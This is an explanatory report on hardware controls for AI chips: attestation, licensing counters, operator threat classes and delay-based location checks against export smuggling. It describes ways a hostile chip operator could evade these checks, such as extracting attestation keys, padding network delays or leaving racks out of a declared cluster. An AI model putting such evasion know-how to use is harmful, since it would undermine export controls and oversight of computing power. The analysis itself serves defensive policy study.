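# Hardware Controls on AI Chips: Separating Decision from Enforcement When the Operator May Tamper

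## Decision points, enforcement points and the operator who owns the chip

Hardware controls on AI chips are mechanisms, inside a processor or attached to it, that limit what the processor can do after its maker has sold it. In a typical design, an authority decides whether a particular chip may run and for how long, and the chip, or a device beside it, enforces that decision. Network engineers have separated decision from enforcement in access control since the late 1990s, but they usually owned the equipment that did the enforcing. With an AI chip, the buyer owns that equipment and may want to remove the control.

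The chips discussed here are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the huge numbers of matrix multiplications needed to train and run neural networks. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed to render images. An accelerator sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, called the host, which sends it work. A large training run links thousands of these servers. Each accelerator also runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls settings such as its clock speed and power draw. Anyone who can replace the firmware can often change how the chip behaves, regardless of what the software above it does.

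### Why governments want control after the sale

Chips can't be copied across a border in seconds, as data and algorithms can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make them attractive to regulators. Large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to hand a chip over, officials can count chips and measure their output, and a small number of firms dominate several steps of production. The affected market is also narrow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

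An export control takes effect when a chip is sold. After that, the seller's contract and the government's law can't physically stop anyone from moving the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that, despite US export controls, lawfully sold chips have been diverted on a large scale to unauthorised places or users. A government that fears smuggling through third countries can extend its ban to them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that would let sales to those countries continue, in which chips reliably report their location and the government can deactivate any that are in the wrong place. They concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing existing controls.

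Sastry and colleagues include remote enforcement through hardware in their list of options, but they disagree among themselves about which of those options, if any, would be desirable. They also warn about privacy and about concentrating power in whoever controls the enforcement mechanism.

### Signatures, nonces, attestation and protected processors

Nearly every proposal uses the same few tools from cryptography and hardware security.

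A digital signature lets a reader check who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since. The writer computes the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to forge a new one. A chip that stores only a licensing body's public key can therefore recognise a genuine licence without holding any secret that a thief could use to forge one. The public key must be stored in memory that the operator cannot rewrite, because otherwise the operator could replace it with its own public key and sign its own licences.

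Signatures do not stop someone from recording a valid message and sending it again later. The questioner can reject such replays by sending a nonce, a number used only once, with each question and accepting only a signed reply that contains it.

In attestation, a device signs a statement that gives its identity, the software it has loaded (usually as a hash of its firmware) and the verifier's nonce. The private key used to sign is stored in the device. If an owner can extract that key and copy it to another machine, that machine can give the same answers, and the statement proves nothing.

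A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that is designed to keep code and data safe from the machine's other software, including its operating system. Cloud companies use these environments to assure customers that the provider's own software cannot read their data. O'Gara and colleagues caution that engineers designed these components, and the secure counters and memories that go with them, to counter threats other than a chip owner trying to escape regulation. They add that using the components for regulation would make them much more of a target.

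### Where the split between deciding and enforcing comes from

The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" come from computer networking, where routers were gaining the ability to reserve bandwidth for particular traffic and network managers wanted rules about who could have it. In *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (RFC 2753 in the series of internet documents), Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) separated the policy decision point, where a decision is made, from the policy enforcement point, where it takes effect. Both definitions appear in the same words in a 1997 draft of the document, published under the same title by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

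When a router receives a request for bandwidth, its enforcement point sends a query about it to the decision point, which is typically on a separate server. The decision point replies, and the enforcement point admits or refuses the traffic. The enforcement point must send the query even when the request carries no policy information, since otherwise a user could escape the rules by leaving that information out.

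Two other ideas in the document reappear in AI chip proposals. One is "soft state", permission that expires unless it is renewed, so that none is left in place after a connection breaks. The other is a prepaid token, modelled on the telephone calling card, whose balance falls as the network is used until service ends at zero. In Yavatkar and colleagues' design, the decision point checks that balance in a database that it keeps or can reach, whereas in the chip proposals the counter that tracks the balance is in the customer's building.

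The zero trust security doctrine adopted the terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" and made them central. Older corporate networks had a guarded perimeter, and anyone who got inside could move around fairly freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assumes that an attacker is already in the network. Being inside is therefore no reason to trust a user or device. Each request for a resource needs its own decision, which grants only the privileges the task requires.

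They divide the decision point into two parts. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, using the organisation's rules along with evidence such as the user's identity, the software on the requesting device and reports of current attacks. The policy administrator puts that decision into effect by issuing any credentials and instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The enforcement point then opens the connection, monitors it and eventually ends it. (For the two terms, the NIST document credits XACML 2.0, an access-control language that came out after RFC 2753.)

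Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain why the location of the enforcement point matters. Once passengers pass the checkpoint, everyone in the departure area is trusted equally, because the checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond its own position. They recommend shrinking the trusted area by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protection. An enforcement point inside an AI chip is about as close as it can be.

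### What an enforcement point has to satisfy

The standard test for such a mechanism is older than either document. In a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered computers that people with different security clearances had to share. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

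- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Security engineers now call this complete mediation: every use passes through the check and no route leads around it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. Without that, nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

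Anderson showed how a real system, the HIS 635 computer, failed. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but programs relied on the GCOS III operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. An accelerator whose licence check is part of a large body of firmware risks the same dilemma.

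The attacker in Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* was a legitimate user who wrote malicious programs but did not own the computer. Anderson states that the concept assumes adequate physical security for the machine, its storage and its terminals, and he left these to existing techniques. He also notes that altering the mechanism by hand destroys its integrity just as surely as altering it by program. In an Air Force computer room, guards and locks protected against physical tampering.

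### What changes when the operator holds the chip

On an office network, an employee with a company laptop might want to open the personnel database. Rose and colleagues allow the enforcement point to be split between a software agent on the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. A malicious employee may well subvert the agent, but the database is still behind the gateway, which is in the company's server room or with a provider the company has chosen.

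An exported accelerator has no separate gateway guarding its resource, which is computation. The buyer already possesses the chip that performs the computation and the circuit meant to ration it, so a buyer who defeats that circuit gets all of the computation. Rose and colleagues observe that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders such as customers, though it may be able to impose some rules on those with a special relationship, such as registered customers. A chip buyer who has accepted licence conditions is rather like a registered customer. But the organisation in the NIST model can always cut off a customer who misbehaves, whereas a chip seller can do so only if the chip's own controls still work.

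Yavatkar and colleagues recommend a secure channel between the decision point and the enforcement point so that nobody can forge or replay messages in transit. The channel protects against outsiders, but it does not stop an operator who owns the enforcement hardware from physically tampering with it.

### One chip through the whole loop

Suppose a data-centre company buys one accelerator under an export approval. The factory has given the chip a permanent device number, its own private key, and the public key of the authoriser, the party that holds the signing keys and issues licences.

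The authoriser first collects evidence by sending the chip a nonce. The chip returns an attestation containing the nonce, its device number and the fingerprint of its firmware. The authoriser can also time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be.

The authoriser's policy engine then makes the decision by comparing the reply with its records. It checks whether the device belongs to an approved buyer, whether the firmware is a permitted version, and whether anyone has reported the chip stolen. Suppose the chip passes all three checks and the policy allows thirty days of ordinary use.

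The authoriser, now acting as policy administrator, writes a licence, a signed message that lets this one device do a limited amount of computation. The message can travel by any route, even on a memory stick, because its validity depends on the signature.

The chip enforces the decision. It verifies the signature on the licence and adds the permitted amount to its usage allowance, a counter that falls as the chip computes. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until another licence arrives. Engineers call a control fail-closed if it stops computation when it receives no valid decision.

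Only one of these four steps, the decision, happens on the authoriser's premises. The evidence originates in the operator's building, the licence passes through the operator's network, and the counter runs on the operator's electricity. The operator gains nothing by blocking the attestation or losing the licence, because its own chip then stops. It would gain from blocking a message that withdraws permission. In both RFC 2753 and the NIST model, the decision point can reverse an earlier approval at any time by sending an order, and an operator can defeat an order by unplugging a cable. Permission that expires by itself removes that option. The operator must then falsify the evidence or break the check and the counter, and how feasible that is depends on who the operator is.

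### Four classes of operator

The operator is whoever runs the chips and has software or physical control of them. The operator is often the owner, but a cloud company may also run machines that belong to an investor. Customers who rent time on those machines are users and usually control much less. Calling a mechanism "secure" means little without specifying the class of operator it has to withstand.

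| Operator | What it controls | What it might try |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The chips, which it uses as agreed | Nothing deliberate, though it can make mistakes or lose chips to thieves |
| Hostile, with software control | The host's operating system, the drivers and the network connection; the casing stays shut | Load altered firmware, replay an old licence, block messages, feed false readings to monitoring software |
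| Hostile, with physical access | The circuit board, power supply and building as well | Cut the power at a chosen moment, probe or rewire the board, swap components, move the chip |
| Well-funded laboratory or state | Specialist equipment and staff as well, plus spare chips to destroy in practice | Image the chip's circuits, edit them, read out its keys, turn one success into a routine process |

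The table includes the honest operator because controls are useful even when the operator is honest. A company may want an inexpensive way to prove that it still has its chips, and accelerators are less attractive to thieves if stolen ones stop working after a month. A hacker who remotely takes over an honest company's servers has roughly the powers of the second class.

The line between the last two classes is moving. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. They also mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for data centres. This work modified boards and did not attack a security circuit, but it suggests that non-state actors can also do physical rework on an industrial scale.

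Operators differ in how much they mind being caught, as well as in access and money. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale for this from Aarne and colleagues (2024). In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly wish to avoid discovery; in a covertly adversarial one, they spend substantially but still want to stay hidden; in an openly adversarial one, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. Operators in the same class can fall at different points on this scale. A state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its partners may be covertly adversarial, and a tamper-evident casing, which nobody can open without leaving a trace, could deter it if inspectors can visit. The trace is of little use against a state that has barred the inspectors, so protection has to come from tamper resistance, meaning how hard and expensive the hardware is to alter.

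## What an attested chip can prove about itself

Before licensing a chip, an authoriser must identify the chip and the firmware it has loaded. This information comes from hardware in the operator's building, but attestation lets the authoriser check it remotely, provided the chip's owner has not obtained the chip's signing key.

### From a key in the silicon to a verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) gives the participants standard names. The attester is the device that has to prove something, and it does so by producing evidence, a set of claims about itself. A verifier judges the evidence and issues an attestation result. A relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to let a laptop onto a network. The manufacturer is usually both the endorser, which vouches that the device can measure its software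 and sign the measurements securely, and the reference value provider, which publishes the measurements that a sound device should produce.

The procedure begins in the factory, where the device gets a private key. If the manufacturer generates the key elsewhere and copies it in, an unencrypted copy exists somewhere in the factory, and the manufacturer has to guard that place. If the device generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave the device, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from the device and not from an attacker.

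The device measures its software each time it starts. Code in read-only memory computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it, and that software does the same for the piece after it. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, the read-only code measures a bootloader, which measures the operating system's kernel. A layer normally doesn't measure itself, and it may not alter the record of its own measurement. Nothing runs before the read-only code to measure it, so the verifier has to trust what the manufacturer says about that code.

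The verifier then sends a nonce, and the device signs it together with its measurements. The nonce shows that the signature is fresh but doesn't date the measurements, which the device may have recorded at start-up months earlier. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but it needs a trustworthy clock. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own, so an exported chip might have to rely on the operator's. They also describe identifiers that a central source broadcasts to every device at intervals. With these, an authoriser with hundreds of thousands of chips wouldn't have to track a separate nonce for each.

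Finally, the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the reference values. The result may be a yes or no, or a list of facts about the device.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who fills it when a chip applies for a licence |
|---|---|
| Attester | The accelerator, usually together with the server's main processor |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which certifies the device's key |
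| Reference value provider | The chip maker, which publishes hashes of approved firmware |
| Verifier | The authoriser, or a service that the chip maker runs |
| Relying party | The authoriser's policy engine, the part of the policy decision point that says yes or no |

The verifier's result is only one input to the policy decision. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Similarly, a smuggled accelerator with unmodified firmware passes attestation as easily as a legal one, so the authoriser also has to look up the device's identity in its own records.

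In many of the use cases in Birkholz and colleagues' RFC, the relying party also controls access to the resource, as a network switch does when it refuses to admit a laptop. An authoriser cannot block access to an exported chip in this way. The RFC's closest case to a chip that stops without a licence is a hardware watchdog, a timer in a protected part of a machine that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. But the watchdog is meant to defeat malware that keeps control of a machine by blocking updates, so the machine's owner wants it to work.

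### What an NVIDIA GPU measures

NVIDIA has offered attestation on its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It is part of confidential computing, the industry's name for running customers' work inside trusted execution environments. NVIDIA left much of the system's design unpublished, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted traffic between its closed software and the hardware, and compared their observations with its patents.

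NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each chip during manufacture. NVIDIA says that in its later Blackwell GPUs, this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

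The verifier requests the report only after this. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch NVIDIA's signed lists of acceptable values. The verifier then checks the records against those lists. If any record doesn't match, the verifier determines that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the customer can switch the GPU to "ready".

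A separate mechanism, secure boot, stops the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. If secure boot works, attestation mainly detects genuine firmware that is out of date or wrongly configured. Outdated firmware matters because an operator might reinstall a version with a known flaw.

NVIDIA runs the remote verification service, the reference value service and the certificate status service. A regulator that used all three would depend on NVIDIA for the endorsement, the reference values and the verdict. The regulator could run its own verifier, but it would still need NVIDIA to certify keys honestly and publish correct hashes.

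### What the server's main processor contributes

On the H100, confidential computing also needs a main processor (CPU) with a trusted execution environment, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory so that the server's operating system and administrators can't read it. This virtual machine runs the GPU driver, sets up encryption keys with the GPU, and holds the customer's code and data before they move to the GPU. The verifier typically runs there too.

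Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. They cite a series of flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions, which the companies have had to fix with updates. Checking a machine therefore requires both the GPU's report, which covers the GPU's firmware, and a separate CPU attestation, which covers the environment that controls the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a procedure that checks both together.

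### From one GPU to a rack

Frontier training runs use thousands of accelerators, so a procedure that covered only one would be of limited use to a regulator. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) states that GPU confidential computing does not yet support work spread over several GPUs. That claim relies on an older paper by Petrie and colleagues and was out of date when the survey was published, because NVIDIA's own documents already described multi-GPU support.

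*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an August 2025 NVIDIA white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, describes a mode for Hopper servers that assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs, which travels over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. Gu and colleagues attribute the omission to performance. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink traffic, again for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide includes a procedure for checking the switches that connect the GPUs. For container deployments, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so a supported server has no GPU outside the protected group.

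Eight-GPU attestation is a documented product, but attestation of a whole rack is better treated as announced. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain. The abstract of a June talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, though it also mentioned an NVIDIA solution for several nodes. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor in this field, listed its support for the rack as "expected" as of 21 October.

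NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal deployment option would pose a further problem for a regulator. It is for AI laboratories that control entire servers and want to keep the infrastructure provider out. Super Protocol lists it for Blackwell's 72-GPU racks. NVIDIA says that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". If the tenant is the laboratory under regulation, the party the regulator wants to check is inside the trusted boundary.

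Larger clusters would require the verifier to combine reports from many racks. Birkholz and colleagues describe how one device can gather evidence from others and report on the layout of the whole, as the main module of a large router does for the router's other modules. This method covers only the components that take part, so an operator could leave some racks out of the declared cluster and run unlicensed work on them. Valid reports from the other racks would not reveal it.

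### What a valid report supports

On its own, a valid report shows only that a key certified by the chip maker signed the measurements after the verifier sent its nonce. If that key has never left the chip, the verifier can also conclude that the report came from a genuine GPU with a known identity, and that the GPU loaded approved firmware when it last started.

The report cannot show that the key is still inside the chip, and Birkholz and colleagues state that an attacker who compromises the key can forge evidence. The maker can revoke the key's certificate, but only after learning of the theft. An authoriser might notice one device identity appearing in too many places, but a careful operator could avoid this by using each copied key for only one machine.

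The attestation report also does not establish that the workload is the one the operator declared. The records cover firmware and configuration, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU runs the customer's programs only after attestation has succeeded. To learn about the workload, a regulator would need monitoring software inside the confidential virtual machine and an attestation that covers that software. According to Ansari, such a system might eventually prove that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation, left out a prohibited dataset, or stayed below a limit on training compute. But the survey also cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that such detailed verification is not currently possible without directly observing the customer's code or data.

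Even perfect evidence about the program would not show whether its inputs are what the operator claims. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can certify that a given program produced an output from a given input. It can also certify that the program fetched its data from a particular source, but not that the data are correct. An operator could therefore feed mislabelled data to an approved training program and get an accurate certificate, even though the description of the data is misleading.

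The report may also miss physical changes to the machine. A hash of the firmware stays the same if someone rewires the circuit board or moves the server to another country. Checking the location requires a separate test, and detecting a rewired board may require sensors or inspectors outside the chip.

A report can also become outdated. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. If an authoriser grants thirty days of use based on one report, that report provides no evidence about the device's state during the rest of the period. Shorter licences, each with a fresh report, reduce the time each report must cover but require more frequent contact.

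Approved firmware can also have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, as an attacker would, with about 4.2 million reads. Confidential mode hid most of the registers, cutting the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, but 1,042 fields were still readable, most of them without public documentation. The system also encrypts the contents of commands to one of the GPU's control processors but leaves some of the surrounding bookkeeping exposed, which could let a hostile host repeat, reorder or drop commands. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and asked it to explain what the readable fields do. None of this involves stealing the signing key, and a GPU with these weaknesses would still pass attestation, because the reference values describe the firmware that NVIDIA approved.

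### Physical access and the vendors' replies

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks it designs against. It includes software attacks, the reinstallation of old software, attacks on the cryptography and the replay of old data. It also includes "basic" physical attacks, such as tapping the connections between components, but excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service. As an example of a sophisticated attack, Gu and colleagues give opening the chip's package to probe its interior, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

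The GPU depends on the CPU, so the combined system can't resist physical attack better than the CPU does. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues reported that they had used physical access to obtain attestation keys from current server CPUs, and that this undermined GPU attestation.

Both CPU makers responded on 28 October. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company does not plan to provide mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier statement that attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists the affected processors as Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and the Xeon 6. Earlier work had applied only to the third generation. Neither notice mentions attestation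 keys or GPUs.

A cloud customer can reasonably accept that exclusion. It mostly fears remote intruders, other tenants and administrators who work through software. The provider controls who enters the building and would risk its business by attacking its customers' machines. A customer who is still uneasy can ask for an audit or switch providers.

A regulator facing a hostile operator has none of these protections. The operator controls the building, can practise unobserved on spare machines for months, and benefits directly from success, because a copied key lets it sign whatever measurements the authoriser expects. The exclusion covers the attack this operator is best placed to carry out. Excluding denial of service matters much less to the regulator, since an operator that blocks attestation only stops its own fail-closed chip from getting licences.

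Ansari judges that the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a state with physical access is substantial but narrowing. NVIDIA's progress from one GPU to eight supports that view on coverage. On physical access, the 2025 finding and the replies to it suggest that the gap is not narrowing, since the vendors have not committed to closing it.

The RFC allows for an untrustworthy owner. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract the device's keys, and that highly protected systems could use specialised hardware to resist physical attack. They also observe that physical possession makes some attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not those that belong to others. Some organisations therefore accept evidence only from machines they own, but a chip regulator can't, because the machines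 it needs to check belong to the operators.

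## Checking where a chip is

An authoriser who knows that a chip is genuine still needs to know which country it is in. The leading proposal is to time the chip's signed replies to a server at a known location, then use the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

The usual ways of locating a device, GPS and internet addresses, work badly for chips in data centres. GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Internet addresses can mislead because a proxy can route traffic through another country. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 of the tightly controlled B300 model. Lava cautioned that the hardware could be somewhere else, according to The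 Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). A smuggler can also use a proxy to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

### Timing a signed reply

Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia. A landmark server (a trusted computer at a known location) in Singapore sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. It stops the clock when the chip's signed reply arrives, then checks the signature.

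If the round trip takes time *t*, and the chip spends time *s* of that on signing, then the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *s*) / 2

where *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The server can't observe *s*. The cautious choice is to set it to zero, which can only make the bound larger.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the signing chip is within about 1,000 km. An operator might build radio links, however, and radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, which raises the safe bound to 1,500 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so either bound rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

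A chip near a border has to reply faster to prove which country it is in. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about one millisecond, including signing time, to prove that it was still in Vietnam. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged it much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

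Extra delay makes a chip look farther away than it is. Cable detours and router queues add some delay, and an operator can add more on purpose. But an operator can't make a chip look nearer than the speed of light allows. The chip can't prepare its answer early, because the answer depends on a nonce that arrives with the message. A helper computer next to the landmark server can't answer sooner, because it lacks the key and has to forward the nonce to the real chip and wait for the reply.

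Because of this asymmetry, an authoriser should require each chip to prove that it is near its approved site, since padding the delays can then only make the chip fail. If the rule instead penalises only chips that appear to be in China, an operator can pad the delays until the chip could be almost anywhere.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a newer IAPS paper, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that operators could also shorten delays by using fast connections and "dark fibre", which is spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. This only defeats a verifier who assumes the operator's connection is slower than it is. For example, if replies over the ordinary internet usually take 10 milliseconds from 500 km away, the verifier might treat every 10-millisecond reply as coming from that distance. An operator with a straight private cable could produce the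 same reply from almost 1,000 km away. The vacuum bound of 1,500 km would still hold because it doesn't depend on the quality of the operator's network, but it gives the verifier a looser estimate.

More landmark servers reduce the need for that choice, since a nearby server confines the chip to a small circle even if the calculation assumes signals travel at the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense server networks near countries with a high diversion risk, along with a central registry of where each chip should be. They add that the servers are also a target, because anyone who controls one can report false travel times.

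### Whoever holds the key

The clock measures the distance to whatever device signed the nonce. An operator who extracts a chip's key can put the key in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which will pass every check while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The location check therefore relies on the same assumption as attestation, that the key has never left the chip.

To address this problem, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes replacing the stored key with a fingerprint of each GPU's hardware. The prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A national scheme would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, so these tests are only limited evidence that the method would work at that scale.

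A reseller who wants to relabel a shipment and disappear may lack the equipment and patience to extract keys from thousands of chips, but a state laboratory might have both.

### Comparison with inspections and declarations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, would use this evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, so they looked for methods that could be running within about a year without a large increase in staff. They rate the methods for checking location as follows.

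| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Works only once the chip is installed and connected |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Needs many staff, and an operator can stage the site |
| Random request to send a chip in | High | Relatively invasive | An operator can swap serial numbers or submit a replica |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | An operator can fake the video |
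| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | An operator can forge papers or hide behind shell companies |

Avellar and Grunewald don't rate sworn declarations separately. The closest item they rate is export documents, which include the buyer's statement of who will use the chips and for what. They expect document checks to work only against operators of low to moderate sophistication. A declaration costs almost nothing and can cover every chip, but its reliability depends on the honesty of the company that signs it.

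Inspectors can see what is in a building, but they can be deceived. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. According to the indictment, one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that equipment works and to look for tampered labels. They also suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then requesting a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip, which an empty case can't produce.

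Delay-based checks are cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The annual figure matches an estimate in Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. These sums cover the measuring equipment but not the staff who would have to investigate each alert.

Ordinary faults would trigger many alerts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, and each would stop replying.

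The most awkward gap is that a chip in a crate can't answer a landmark server, and many diversions happen while chips are in transit. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. A chip diverted this way might never answer a ping, but a missing reply is evidence of diversion if the authoriser has a list of every chip sold and a deadline for the first reply. An inspector who visits only declared buildings doesn't get this evidence. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors who relied heavily on checks at known facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

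*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar ranking by a different method. It assessed whether each way of checking location was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer location from the surrounding network all fell short on security, and some also did on accuracy or verifiability. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

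The two studies disagree about asking operators to send chips in. Avellar and Grunewald rate this highly because a deadline of 24 to 48 hours makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The CSET team rejects it as not secure enough. Both acknowledge that any method can be evaded, so they disagree partly about how much evasion a method can allow and still be useful.

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks did. This is strong evidence about how the two methods rank on cost-effectiveness, but it doesn't show how many diverted chips either would catch in practice. The total number of diverted chips is unknown. Feldgoise pointed out that indictments and press investigations give only a minimum, while Tavenner cited one estimate of more than 450,000 advanced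 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

CSET's conclusion is also more cautious than the simulation might suggest. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price it calls "feasible but non-trivial", but it also sees significant shortcomings that it thinks policymakers have neglected. It favours a central system of delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. One body would track where each chip should be, even after it changed hands, and a third party certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

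### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a system of this kind, though it launched the system as a tool for managing data centres. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company was building an optional software agent for customers to install on their own machines. The agent would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions, and the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers would give an approximate location. NVIDIA planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

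The product, Fleet Intelligence, collects each chip's power use, temperature, hardware condition, configuration and network delay. The software signs this data with the chip's built-in certificate and sends it to NVIDIA's verification servers, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article that draws on The Register. NVIDIA told Reuters that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, according to Infobae, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

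On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* also reported that NVIDIA would check customers' sites after delivery. The company said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

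That number is large for a new system, but it is less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled in two years. Until the announcement, customers also chose whether to install the software, and a smuggler would be unlikely to do so. The new requirement partly addresses this selection problem by covering some companies that might have preferred not to take part. It is less clear how it would reach a shell company that never opens a data centre.

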